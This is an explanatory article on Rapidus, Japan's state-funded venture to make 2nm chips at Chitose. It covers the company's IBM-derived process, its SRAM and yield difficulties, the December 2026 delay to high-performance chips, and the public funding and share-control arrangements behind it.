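# Rapidus: Japan's state-backed attempt to manufacture 2-nanometre chips

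## Why Japan founded Rapidus, and what a 2nm chip is

Rapidus is a Tokyo company that eight large Japanese firms founded in August 2022 to manufacture leading-edge logic chips, which process data rather than store it. Its technology, called 2nm, comes from joint work with IBM, and its first plant is in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. The Japanese state has provided most of the money. In December 2026 Rapidus still planned to start commercial production between October 2027 and March 2028, but had postponed some of its most advanced chips to the year starting in April 2028 or later, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026).

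### From half the world market to less than a tenth

*Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025), a history of the country's chip policy, puts Japan's share of the world semiconductor market at roughly a quarter in 1980 and 48% in 1986, when it overtook the United States. Estimates of the peak vary. For 1988, CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* gives 51% of world sales, while *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry*, by the industry analyst Hutcheson, gives 46%. Japanese makers were most successful in DRAM, the memory that holds the data a computer is working on, and had about 80% of that market in 1987.

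By 2023 Japan's share of all chip sales was below 10%, and no Japanese company ranked among the ten largest chipmakers by revenue. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which supervises and funds Rapidus, reports similar figures. Its 2025 chip strategy summary, *半導体・デジタル産業戦略の今後の方向性*, includes a chart covering 1999 to 2024 in which Japan's share falls from 12% to 10% and then to 7%.

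Some of the causes that Negrine and colleagues list were external. In 1986 the United States, which accused Japanese firms of selling below cost, obtained an agreement that set a minimum price for their DRAM abroad. Samsung and other Korean makers charged less. The yen had also risen steeply after the Plaza Accord of 1985, a currency agreement among large economies, making Japanese exports more expensive. Then the asset bubble burst in the early 1990s and credit became scarce, while Korean and Taiwanese firms were sharply increasing their spending on plants.

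The trade agreement is unlikely to explain all of Japan's decline. Its floor prices also raised Japanese chipmakers' profits for a while, and Japan's market share kept rising for two years after the signing. Hutcheson dates the real drop from 1992, and by 1994 Japan's share had fallen back to its 1983 level.

A change in how the industry divided its work matters more for Rapidus. Until the 1980s, one firm usually designed, made and sold a chip. As plants grew more expensive, many firms kept the design work and paid a specialist manufacturer, called a foundry, to make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan led this change. Japan's electronics groups mostly kept their own plants and a broad range of chips, centred on memory, and they built for mainframes when the growth was in personal computers. Some offered to manufacture for outside designers, but they wanted to know a good deal about the products, and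 the designers feared that the manufacturers would copy them. TSMC's charter forbade it to design or sell chips under its own name, so its customers had less reason to fear copying. Rapidus is a late attempt, some thirty-five years after TSMC, to build a Japanese company of the same kind.

Critics of state-backed chipmaking can cite Elpida Memory as a precedent. Hitachi and NEC formed it in 1999 from their DRAM businesses, it later added Mitsubishi Electric's, and at one point it was the world's third-largest DRAM maker. After the 2008 financial crisis, low prices and a strong yen hurt the company. The government put in public money, but Elpida still went bankrupt in February 2012, and the American company Micron bought it the next year. The parallel with Rapidus is loose, because Rapidus has ample public money but nothing on sale yet. Elpida already had a proven product, working factories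 and a market position, and failed because it could not earn enough from them. Its failure is good evidence that state support alone does not carry a chipmaker through a bad market, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a newcomer can master a new process.

### The founding

NBR's *The Japanese Semiconductor Renaissance* points out that Japan never lost its strength in chipmaking equipment and materials. But its chip plants worked mostly at the 40nm generation, which suits cars and industrial machines but is many generations behind the leading plants in Taiwan and South Korea. Negrine and colleagues name two shocks that made this lag look dangerous: the pandemic, when chip shortages stopped car production lines, and the growing tension between the United States and China, with so much of the world's advanced production in Taiwan. The US, EU and Chinese governments were also subsidising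 their own chip plants.

Japan and the United States laid the diplomatic groundwork for Rapidus in 2022. President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida discussed cooperation on semiconductors when they met in Tokyo in May. On 29 July, their foreign and trade ministers discussed developing chips jointly. Rapidus was founded on 10 August.

Its eight shareholders were the carmaker Toyota and its parts supplier Denso, the electronics companies Sony and NEC, the telecommunications groups NTT and SoftBank, the memory maker Kioxia, and MUFG Bank. Together they put in ¥7.3 billion. Negrine and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching mass production would cost about ¥5 trillion, nearly 700 times as much, so the founders must have expected most of the money to come from elsewhere. Tetsuro Higashi, the chairman, had earlier led Tokyo Electron, a large maker of chipmaking equipment. Atsuyoshi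 Koike, the president, had led the Japanese subsidiary of Western Digital, an American maker of data storage.

In December 2022, METI set up the Leading-edge Semiconductor Technology Center (LSTC), a research body intended to work alongside Rapidus and carry out joint research with the United States. Universities, companies and foreign partners are to do research and train engineers at the center, and Rapidus is to do the manufacturing.

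Japan had tried joint chip projects before. From 1976 to 1979, the government brought rival firms into one laboratory for the VLSI project, with subsidies of roughly $150 million. How much the project contributed to Japan's rise is disputed, and the firms did not send their best people. The main difference from Rapidus, according to Negrine and colleagues, is that the VLSI firms were already competitive manufacturers looking for better techniques, whereas Rapidus has to become a manufacturer in a branch of the industry where Japan has no existing base.

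### How a foundry works with its customers

A foundry's customers are mostly fabless companies, such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, which design chips but have no factories to make them. The foundry first gives the designer a process design kit (PDK), a set of files with rules for drawing circuits (such as how narrow a wire may be and how close two wires may run) and models that predict how the transistors will behave. The designer lays out the chip under those rules, simulates it, and sends the finished layout to the foundry. The foundry turns the layout into masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print the circuit layer by layer on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across that holds many copies of the chip. The chips are then tested, cut apart and packaged.

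A layout drawn for one foundry's design kit does not carry over to another's, so a customer who switches foundries has to redo much of the design and pay for new masks long before seeing a finished chip. This is a serious obstacle for a foundry with no track record. Foundries also usually prepare several versions of their kit for chips with different performance needs, according to 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), which cites the newspaper Nikkei.

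### What "2nm" names

"2nm" is a label for a generation of technology, and no part of the transistor measures 2 nanometres. Such figures once matched a length on the chip, but they have long been shrinking faster than the parts. Press reports give Rapidus's process a density of about 237 million transistors per square millimetre, or an average of one transistor in a square about 65 nanometres on each side.

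The 2nm generation changes the transistor's shape. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on an electrode, the gate, controls whether current flows through a silicon channel. The shorter the channel, the harder it is to stop the current completely, and the current that leaks through wastes power. In the previous design, the FinFET, the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers it on three sides. In the new design, the gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin silicon sheets and the gate surrounds each sheet on all sides. To make one, the manufacturer grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium, and fills the gaps, which are only about ten nanometres high, with an insulator and the gate metal.

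TSMC moved to gate-all-around transistors only with its 2nm generation, so Rapidus can skip the FinFET instead of spending years catching up on it. This is an argument for starting at 2nm, but perhaps only a partial one, because much of a manufacturer's skill lies in the many other production steps, which experienced foundries have practised for decades. Negrine and colleagues call the jump from 40nm to 2nm unprecedented.

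The finest layers also require extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV). EUV machines print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in older machines, which allows much finer lines. Air and glass absorb light of that wavelength, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. Japan funded an EUV project in Tsukuba, but Canon and Nikon, its two makers of lithography machines, abandoned the technology. Japanese suppliers such as Hoya (masks), JSR (the light-sensitive coating) and Shin-Etsu (wafers) fared better and remain part of the EUV supply chain worldwide.

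### From one transistor to a product

Rapidus made gate-all-around transistors at Chitose in July 2025 and confirmed that they worked, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, the ministry's summary of the company's implementation plan. Making a working transistor is the first step in developing a new process, and a modest one, because a few good devices on a test wafer are enough to show that the design can switch.

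A working memory cell is harder to make than a single working transistor. SRAM is fast memory built into a processor from the same transistors as its logic. A standard cell uses six transistors to hold one bit. Four form a loop that keeps the cell's state, and two connect the loop to the wiring. If the two halves of the loop differ too much, the cell can lose its bit. Sixty-four megabytes of SRAM take more than three billion transistors, packed about as tightly as the process allows, so a working memory array is evidence of uniformity that a single transistor cannot provide. In November 2026, Shilov (2026) relayed reports in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that Rapidus had working transistors but was struggling to make working memory from them.

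To make a usable design kit, engineers fit its models to measurements from real wafers. The kit also needs SRAM blocks that the foundry can vouch for, because nearly every processor design uses them. While the transistors are still changing, the numbers in the kit change too, and a designer who commits early may have to redo the work. Foundries therefore release preliminary kits first. According to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026), Rapidus released one for early evaluation in December 2025. It planned to issue full kits in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027.

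Then there is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A speck of dust or a badly printed line can ruin a chip, and a large chip is likelier to catch one than a small chip. The simplest model scatters defects at random. If there are D defects per square centimetre, a chip with an area of A square centimetres escapes them all with probability

$$Y = e^{-AD}.$$

Suppose D is 0.2 (an illustrative figure, not Rapidus's). A chip of one square centimetre then has a yield of 82%, while a chip of eight square centimetres, about the size of a large AI processor, has a yield of 20%. Processing the wafer costs much the same either way, so the cost of each good chip depends heavily on yield. In its summary of the plan, METI highlights the electrical performance of Rapidus's transistors and its yield as things the company still has to improve. The remedies for low yield are finding the best process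 settings, doing more trial runs, and controlling dust in the clean room more strictly.

Volume production requires dependable memory cells (SRAM), a design kit, good yield and customer designs. Work on these steps overlaps. A foundry sends out early kits while its SRAM is still poor, and it keeps raising yield long after the first sale. But it cannot finish a step until the one it depends on works reliably. A kit without dependable SRAM is of little use to a processor designer, and a plant with excellent yield on test chips earns nothing until a customer supplies a design.

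### The planned generations

METI selected Rapidus for support under its next-generation chip programme on 21 November 2025, according to METI's *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026). The implementation plan from that month schedules 2nm production to start in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028. A new generation is to follow every two to three years, first 1.4nm and then 1.0nm. If 2nm starts on time, 1.4nm would follow between late 2029 and early 2031, and 1.0nm between late 2031 and early 2034. METI has since published an amended plan with the same timetable.

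These are intentions, and the pace is demanding because Rapidus has to develop 1.4nm chips while its 2nm chips are still earning nothing. The plan already calls for full-scale research on 1.4nm. The company meant to supply fabless designers of custom chips for AI data centres first and makers of cars and robots afterwards, but the postponement of December 2026 has reversed that order.

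## The Chitose plant: from IBM's process to a delayed production start

### What IBM supplied

Rapidus took its 2nm process from IBM. In 2021 IBM presented a chip with 2nm nanosheet transistors, made at its research laboratory in Albany, New York. IBM Research's *Leading the future of semiconductors in Japan* projects 45% better performance or 75% better energy efficiency than 7nm chips, but notes that the devices were still at an early stage. In December 2022 the two companies announced that they would develop the technology together and that Rapidus would mass-produce it (Government of Japan, 2024).

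More than 150 Rapidus engineers then worked in Albany during 2023 and 2024 to learn the process, and roughly 80 of them later went to Chitose to transfer it and tune it for production, according to IBM figures in Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026). But IBM no longer runs any chip plants, as heise online's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* points out. Rapidus therefore had only a research line to copy, whereas an established chipmaker opening a second plant can copy the settings of one that already makes chips for sale.

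A research team needs only some transistors on some wafers to perform well, but a foundry has to make nearly the same transistor everywhere on every wafer, for years. For example, one etching step removes the silicon-germanium from between the silicon sheets. If it also removes slightly more silicon at the edge of the wafer than at the centre, the sheets near the edge come out thinner, and the transistors there switch on at a different voltage. Researchers can measure just the good transistors in the middle, but a foundry also has to sell chips from near the edge, because the outer two centimetres of a 300 mm wafer make up a quarter of its area.

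Small losses also compound, because a leading-edge process has on the order of a thousand steps. If each of 1,000 steps left 99.9% of the chips intact, only about 37% would survive them all. A laboratory might never notice a loss of one in a thousand. The same settings also give slightly different results on different machines, so the engineers in Chitose had to work out many of the settings again.

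### Building the plant

Rapidus began building its first plant, IIM-1, in the Bibi district of Chitose in September 2023, and the clean room was ready in 2024. NEDO, a public research-funding agency, owns the building and the machines. In December 2024 ASML delivered an EUV scanner, the first in Japan suitable for mass production. The scanner printed its first pattern on 1 April 2025, and the pilot line, a small production line for developing the process, started the same month. Rapidus made its first 2nm transistors in July. Koike, the company's president, attributed that pace to the scanner's quick installation, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Unveils 2nm Progress* (2025).

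METI dates the preliminary design kit to December 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports that it reached early customers in the first quarter of 2026. Design & Reuse, a trade site for chip designers, reports that Rapidus met its fiscal 2025 goals for front-end work (making the circuits on the wafer). In June 2026 METI said that outside experts had reviewed the project and found enough progress to approve the next year's plan.

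Rapidus had largely kept to its dates until then, and 22 months from groundbreaking to a working transistor is fast. But a well-funded company with good suppliers and an experienced partner can get a plant, a scanner and a preliminary kit. These are weaker evidence that the process gives the same result every time.

### What the first prototype showed

On 18 July 2025 Koike told reporters that Rapidus had printed 2nm circuits on wafers the week before. He did not disclose how many of the chips worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025). The company said early test wafers were reaching the expected electrical characteristics. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* concluded that the machines were operating as planned and development was going well.

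The conclusion about the machines is reasonable, because a gate-all-around transistor switches only if a long series of steps has gone roughly right, and a badly faulty machine would probably have prevented that. It is harder to judge whether development was going well, because Rapidus gave no electrical data and no yield, as heise online noted. Engineers would want to know the voltage at which the transistors turn on, how much current they carry when on and leak when off, and above all how much these values vary across a wafer. A year later, in July 2026, the company had still not published a yield figure.

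The reported density is 237.31 million transistors per square millimetre. Engineers calculate such figures from the layout of standard circuit blocks, dividing the number of transistors in a block by its area. The density therefore describes how tightly a customer may pack a circuit under the design rules. It suggests that Rapidus is aiming for a true 2nm-class process and has not loosened the rules to make manufacturing easier. But it is not measured on finished chips and does not depend on how many of them work.

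### Processing wafers one at a time

Rapidus differs from other foundries mainly in how it moves wafers through the plant. All leading foundries print and etch wafers one at a time, but for some steps, such as heating and cleaning, a conventional plant puts many wafers into one furnace or tank. IIM-1 handles wafers one at a time in every front-end step. Rapidus plans to feed data from each wafer into AI models, and says this will raise yield faster and shorten the time a wafer spends in the plant.

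To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a furnace heats 100 wafers in four hours, while a single-wafer chamber heats one in ten minutes. With the chamber, engineers can measure each wafer and correct the setting before heating the next, so they can try 24 settings in four hours. With the furnace, they can try only one in that time, and a wrong setting affects all 100 wafers.

The furnace, however, processes 25 wafers an hour and the chamber only six, so the plant would need about four chambers to equal one furnace's output. The extra chambers would take money and floor space, and because no two behave exactly alike, engineers would also have to keep them producing consistent results. These drawbacks matter little on a pilot line, where the purpose is to learn, but they would matter much more at the 25,000 wafers a month that Rapidus eventually plans to process.

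Processing each wafer faster could greatly help Rapidus meet its deadline. The company has about 300 days between early December 2026 and the start of October 2027. If a wafer takes 100 days to pass through every step, engineers can complete three successive rounds of corrections, each based on the finished results of the last, whereas at 50 days they can complete six. In practice they learn more often than this, because they run many experiments side by side and test half-built wafers, but some faults appear only in a finished circuit.

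### Why large chips come last

The formula for yield, $Y = e^{-AD}$, helps to explain why a new plant can be ready for some customers long before others. Suppose that a process has 0.5 defects per square centimetre. This figure is illustrative, since Rapidus's own is not public. For a chip of 1 cm² and a chip of 8 cm², the yields are

$$e^{-1 \times 0.5} \approx 61\%, \qquad e^{-8 \times 0.5} \approx 2\%.$$

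A 300 mm wafer has room for about 640 of the small chips, of which about 390 would work, or about 65 of the large ones, of which on average one would work. For half of the large chips to work, the plant would have to cut its defects to about 0.09 per square centimetre, less than a fifth of the starting level. About 92% of the small chips would then work.

Real plants do somewhat better with large chips than the formula predicts, because defects tend to cluster, and several defects on one chip ruin only that chip. Designers also add spare circuits, or sell a processor with a few faulty cores as a cheaper model. Even so, large processors for AI data centres need a much cleaner process than small chips.

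Koike said in April 2026 that Rapidus was on track to reach its yield targets as fast as possible, according to The Nation's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production*. The company had just opened an analysis centre next to the pilot line, where engineers examine finished chips to find out why some fail. Rapidus had not published its yield, so outsiders could not check Koike's statement.

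### The reports of November 2026

Around 10 November 2026, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Rapidus could not yet make usable SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. According to 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, the company had needed to solve this by the summer to start 2nm production on time, so it was at least months behind. The sources also said the engineers were under heavy pressure to speed up.

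An SRAM cell is hard to make because its six transistors must meet two opposing demands. The loop that stores the bit must keep its state during a read despite disturbance from the wiring, but the wiring must be able to overpower the loop during a write through the two connecting transistors. Making those two stronger helps writing but makes a read more likely to change the stored bit. The cell works only if the relative strengths of all six transistors stay within a narrow range, and at 2nm very small manufacturing errors can push them out of it.

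Failures must also be extremely rare. If a processor has 500 million cells and each fails with probability p, the chance that all of them work is about

$$e^{-500{,}000{,}000 \, p}.$$

If each chip has 500 million memory cells and one cell in a billion fails, 61% of chips have flawless memory. If one in a million fails, the average chip has 500 bad cells. Spare rows of memory can replace a few bad cells, but rarely hundreds spread across the chip. If the variation between cells follows a bell curve, a failure rate of one in a billion means that cells must work even six standard deviations from the average. Rapidus's transistors could therefore have met expectations on average in July 2025 and still have varied too much for memory.

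It is unclear how bad the reported problem was. 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026), another summary of the Bloomberg report, says that Rapidus had not made a single working SRAM cell. 东方财富网 describes the missed goal as stable production of SRAM. If no cell worked, something basic would be wrong with the process or the cell's design. If many cells worked but too many failed, Rapidus would have a common problem of process development, though a serious one so close to production. Either problem would be late, because the first test runs of a new process usually include small chips with simple SRAM cells, according to heise online, and by November 2026 Rapidus had been making test wafers for 16 months.

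Two other Japanese outlets described different problems. The news agency Jiji reported that Rapidus was struggling to raise its yield and that mass production would probably slip into fiscal 2028, according to FACTA's *スクープ！／ラピダス「27年度量産」絶望* (2026). FACTA, a monthly business magazine, argued that the situation was worse because work on the design kit was far behind, and it called production in fiscal 2027 hopeless. These accounts are compatible, since a foundry cannot finish a kit for processors without reliable memory cells, and transistors that vary too much hurt both memory and yield. But the reports may have come from the same few people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

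Rapidus replied on 11 November that it was still working towards a start in the second half of fiscal 2027 and that the details of its development were confidential, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). Rapidus did not say whether the memory worked. Ryosei Akazawa, the minister in charge of METI, rejected the reports at a press conference on 13 November. He insisted that the project was going as originally planned and cited a review by outside experts in September.

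The review deserves some weight, because experts working for the ministry can see data that journalists cannot. But METI both funds and supervises Rapidus, and FACTA accused the ministry of accepting the experts' verdict uncritically. A favourable review is also compatible with a missed SRAM deadline. In September the summer deadline had only just passed, and the reviewers could have known about the problem and judged that Rapidus would catch up.

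### One start date becomes two

Three weeks later, on 3 December 2026, Rapidus confirmed that some chips would be late. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company would start production in phases, according to البيان's *«رابيدوس» اليابانية تؤجل إنتاج بعض رقائقها المتقدمة إلى 2029* (2026). Nikkei reported the same day that the phases follow two versions of the design kit. The standard version is for chips in cars and robots, and the high-performance one is for those in AI data centres. The expected dates for the kits come from 新浪财经's *日本Rapidus公司将推迟高端AI芯片的大规模生产* (2026), a Chinese news brief.

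| | Earlier plan | Plan in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design kit | Fiscal 2026 (to March 2027) | Early 2027 at the earliest |
| High-performance design kit | Fiscal 2026 (to March 2027) | Around 2028 |
| Start of production, standard chips | October 2027 to March 2028 | October 2027 to March 2028 |
| Start of production, high-performance chips | October 2027 to March 2028 | April 2028 or later |

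Nikkei reported that Rapidus had originally planned to release both versions in fiscal 2026, while Reuters reported that it had planned to develop one kit to suit all its customers. The two versions may have been meant to form a single package. Either way, customers for AI chips will wait longer than Rapidus had planned.

Rapidus blames the delay on rising demand for performance. The spokesperson said AI is developing so fast that fabless companies keep raising their technical requirements. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an executive similarly told Nikkei that "customer demands continue to grow". The high-performance kit covers more complex circuits, so changes to it take longer. TSMC also starts with the easier version, so this order is not unusual.

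According to 环球网's summary, Nikkei also reported that Rapidus still had problems with the production technology it needs for stable output, that work to improve its memory cells was well behind, and that yield would take time to rise even after production began. This account is milder than the claim that the SRAM did not work at all, but it concerns the same part of the chip that Bloomberg's sources described.

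The two explanations are compatible. A faster chip needs transistors that vary less and memory that runs faster, and a foundry with a mature process could meet more requests for such chips without changing its schedule. Rising demands from customers may well have made the high-performance kit harder to finish. But if the November reports were right that Rapidus had already set a summer deadline for the memory cells, later requests do not explain why it missed that deadline.

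The December announcement partly confirms those reports. Jiji's sources expected production to slip into fiscal 2028, and production of AI chips has now been delayed until then. FACTA wrote that the design kit was in trouble, and one version is now about a year late. But the date for standard chips has not changed, so FACTA's claim that production in fiscal 2027 was hopeless remains a forecast. The announcement also did not establish whether the SRAM works.

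If the standard kit comes out in early 2027, customers will have at most about a year to finish a design, have masks made and test the first chips before production is due to start. Designing a complex processor often takes longer than that, so the first products will probably be simple chips, or designs that customers began with the preliminary kit of December 2025. The schedule for high-performance chips is also tight. With a kit around 2028, starting production before April 2029 would be quick, so a later start may be more realistic.

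The standard kit will also be the first good public test of the two explanations. Chips for cars and robots need SRAM too, so if the memory cells are the main obstacle, this kit should also be delayed, or be released without memory blocks that Rapidus can vouch for. If Rapidus releases it on time with memory blocks tested on wafers from Chitose, the company's explanation will look much stronger.

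## Public money and state control

The state has paid for nearly all of the process development at Chitose. By June 2026 it had committed about ¥2.6 trillion, while private shareholders had put in about ¥175 billion, or 6% of the total. Most of the public money comes through research contracts, under which NEDO pays Rapidus to develop the 2nm process. Since February 2026 the state has also bought shares in Rapidus through another public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA).

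### Adding up the support

METI set out the planned support year by year in April 2026:

| Form of support | Fiscal year | Amount | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research contracts | Up to 2025 | About ¥1.7 trillion | Approved |
| Research contracts | 2026 | About ¥630 billion | Approved |
| Research contracts | 2027 | About ¥300 billion | Planned |
| Shares | 2025 | ¥100 billion | Paid in February 2026 |
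| Shares | 2026 | ¥150 billion | Paid by June 2026 |
| **Total** | | **About ¥2.9 trillion** | |

News reports give other totals because they count different things. Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* gives about ¥2.4 trillion, which covers only the approved research contracts. TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), citing the broadcaster NHK, gives ¥2.6 trillion, which matches those contracts plus the ¥250 billion of shares. In *〈政府出資は4000億円へ〉国の強力支援を正当化する｢究極の顧客｣､ラピダスが挑む2ナノ半導体量産化という高い山*, Yokoyama (2026) expects about ¥3 trillion by fiscal 2027. Adding the research money planned for that year and a further ¥150 billion of shares that METI has requested gives that figure.

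On 19 October 2026 a panel advising the finance minister learned that METI wants to buy another ¥400 billion of Rapidus shares, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). The ministry wants ¥150 billion in each of fiscal 2027 and 2028, and ¥100 billion in fiscal 2029. This would bring the state's shareholding to ¥650 billion and its total support to about ¥3.3 trillion. The plan was still a request in early December. The cabinet normally adopts its draft budget in late December, and parliament votes on it afterwards.

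### What the project needs

In the plan that METI approved in December 2025, the 2nm generation costs a little over ¥4 trillion: about ¥2.6 trillion for research and development and ¥1.6 trillion for production equipment. The 1.4nm generation adds ¥3 trillion or more, for a total above ¥7 trillion. The ¥5 trillion figure often quoted in the press is an older estimate for 2nm alone.

The research contracts in the table also come to about ¥2.6 trillion, so the state is paying essentially all of the research costs for 2nm. Rapidus has to raise most of the money for production and for 1.4nm elsewhere. It aims to raise about ¥1 trillion from private shareholders and at least ¥2 trillion in bank loans, some of them state-guaranteed. With the ¥2.9 trillion of public support, that makes ¥5.9 trillion, leaving at least ¥1.1 trillion to find. METI's proposed share purchases would cover ¥400 billion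 of this. The rest would have to come from larger loans, Rapidus's sales, or further state support, which METI says it will consider in fiscal 2027 and 2028.

Rapidus's ability to borrow depends on its share capital. If the company fails, its lenders have a claim on what is left before its shareholders do, so banks want to see enough share capital to absorb losses first. Kwon (2026), in *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토*, gives this as the reason for the new state investment. Yokoyama cites reports that Japan's three largest banks are considering loans of about ¥2 trillion, though these may not go ahead. Rapidus had raised ¥424.95 billion in share capital by June 2026, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). If it borrowed ¥2 trillion on top of that, shareholders would have supplied about 18% of the combined sum, or 29% if the state invested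 another ¥400 billion. These percentages ignore losses, which reduce the capital available to protect lenders.

### The February 2026 round

On 27 February 2026 the government announced that Rapidus had raised ¥267.6 billion, with ¥100 billion from IPA and ¥167.6 billion from 32 companies. The companies' contribution was well above the ¥130 billion expected in November. Koike said investors' understanding had grown as Rapidus explained its progress with test transistors. Akazawa, the METI minister, took the extra money as a sign that private companies' expectations were rising.

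Private investment in Rapidus is a fairly weak sign of commercial confidence. The 32 companies invested an average of about ¥5 billion each, which a large company can afford to lose, and private shareholders have so far supplied less than a fifth of the ¥1 trillion that Rapidus wants from them. Yokoyama asks in a heading whether the private investment is "みかじめ料", or protection money, suggesting that some companies may have paid to stay on good terms with the government. Bank loans without a state guarantee would be better evidence of confidence.

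### The legal basis

Japan had to change the law before it could buy the shares. A 2025 amendment to the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing allows METI to select a company to make advanced chips. According to METI's summary of the bill, IPA may then buy shares in the company, give it plant and equipment in exchange for shares, and guarantee its debts. Rapidus applied in September 2025. An advisory council reviewed its plan and recommended it on 18 November, on condition that the government monitor its progress. METI selected the company three days later.

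The selection notice limits the scheme to chips containing a circuit of six gate-all-around transistors that takes up no more than 0.0187 square micrometres, the area of a square about 137 nanometres on each side. The notice does not name the circuit, but the description fits an SRAM cell, the part that Rapidus was reportedly struggling to make in November 2026. Chipmakers often make unreliable SRAM cells larger, because larger transistors vary less. Rapidus can do this only to a limited extent, since a chip whose cells all exceed the size limit would not qualify.

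### How the state controls its shares

The government wanted to be the largest shareholder without running the company. METI's reasons are that managers need to decide quickly and that visible state control could put off foreign customers and lenders. The government therefore split its powers into those for normal times and those for a crisis.

In normal times IPA may hold at most one percentage point more of the votes than the largest private shareholder. In February this gave it 11.5%, which implies that the largest private shareholder had about 10.5%. The rest of IPA's shares carry no votes. If shareholders cannot agree on appointing directors, issuing shares or changing the company's rules for a stock listing, IPA can decide after consulting the company and the other shareholders.

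One of IPA's shares is a golden share, which lets it veto some major decisions, such as dissolving the company or changing its articles of association. The government reportedly made this a condition of investing (TrendForce, *Japan Reportedly Demands Golden Share in Rapidus*, 2025). Rapidus's chief financial officer, Murakami, said the veto was for economic security problems and was unlikely to hinder the company. But METI's criteria, which took effect on 17 February 2026, also allow a veto when a decision would make the government's chip policy hard to achieve, and a minister could apply that to many commercial decisions.

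In a crisis, IPA can convert its non-voting shares into voting ones. METI's criteria set two conditions. First, one of these must have happened:

- Rapidus is likely to run out of money, or to owe more than it owns, in the short to medium term, even after trying to improve its business.
- Its main executives are unable to work for a long period.
- It has falsified its accounts, broken the law, seriously breached a contract or lied to the government.

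Second, talks with the company must have failed to produce a realistic prospect of improvement. A technical delay such as the one in December 2026 is not enough unless it threatens the company's solvency.

The state's share of the capital differs greatly from its share of the votes. After the June investment, it had supplied ¥250 billion of the ¥424.95 billion, or 59%, but Murakami said in February that private shareholders would keep more than 80% of the votes in normal times. He said the state would have over two-thirds after a conversion. Jiji Press's *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026) puts the state's maximum share of the votes at 40%, probably because it describes the position in February, when the state had supplied only 36% of the capital.

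Japanese company law requires a two-thirds majority for the biggest decisions, such as a merger, but a simple majority is normally enough to replace the directors. So even if conversion gave the state votes only in proportion to its 59% share of the capital, it could still replace them.

### Who owns the plant

Rapidus built the Chitose plant under its research contracts, so the plant belongs to NEDO. The government intends to transfer it to Rapidus in exchange for shares, according to Reuters' *経産省、ラピダスに財投からの追加出資と税制優遇措置を要求* (2026). METI has asked for relief from the property tax that the transfer would trigger.

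The transfer involves no new cash because the state has already paid for the plant. Adding the plant's value to the ¥2.9 trillion would therefore count the same money twice. But the valuation will matter a great deal to the other shareholders. If the government valued the plant at a hypothetical ¥1 trillion and received shares at the price investors have paid so far, the state's share of the capital would rise from 59% to 88%. A lower valuation would leave private shareholders with more of the company, at taxpayers' expense. The cap on IPA's votes in normal times would apply either way.

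### When the money might come back

Rapidus aims to reach positive operating cash flow around fiscal 2029, so that its daily business brings in more cash than it uses. Around fiscal 2031, it aims to reach positive free cash flow, which also counts spending on plants and machines, and to list on the stock market. A listing would let the state sell its shares.

These targets predate the delay to high-performance chips. If those chips enter production in April 2028 at the earliest, Rapidus will have at most two years of sales from them by the end of fiscal 2029. Positive free cash flow by fiscal 2031 looks even harder, because the company also plans to spend ¥3 trillion or more on 1.4nm. If the state ends up with 60% of the company after spending ¥3.3 trillion, Rapidus would have to be worth about ¥5.5 trillion for taxpayers to get their money back.

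METI nevertheless argues that a return is becoming more likely. It has asked for the Fiscal Investment and Loan Program to fund the fiscal 2027 share purchase, instead of the ordinary budget, which paid for the earlier ones. The programme raises money by selling government bonds and invests it expecting to recover it later. METI justified the change in August by saying that Rapidus was getting closer to commercial production. The problems reported since then have weakened that argument.

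### Is the spending justified?

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi justifies the project on grounds of economic security. She wrote in February that generative AI and robotics need the kind of chips Rapidus plans to make, and that the project would shape Japan's economic future. A domestic plant could be valuable if a war or blockade cut off supplies from Taiwan, but it would have to make enough of the chips that Japanese companies need, and Rapidus has not yet shown that it can.

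Supporters also point to the benefits for Hokkaido. By February 2026, 51 chip-related companies had decided to open offices or other sites in and around Chitose, according to METI. Rapidus employed about 950 people in Hokkaido, including temporary staff, and more than 2,200 construction workers were on site each day. These benefits are real but small for the public money spent. The construction work is temporary, and the ¥1.7 trillion in research contracts up to fiscal 2025 comes to about ¥1.8 billion for each Rapidus job in Hokkaido.

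A more general argument is that private finance will not take on some long and risky projects that would benefit the country. The Ministry of Finance's *財政投融資リポート2025* (2025) uses this argument to justify state investment in general. It partly fits Rapidus, because a secure supply of chips would benefit many companies that have not invested in the plant, so private investors have too little reason to pay for it. But investors may also be holding back because they think Rapidus will fail, which would not be a market failure.

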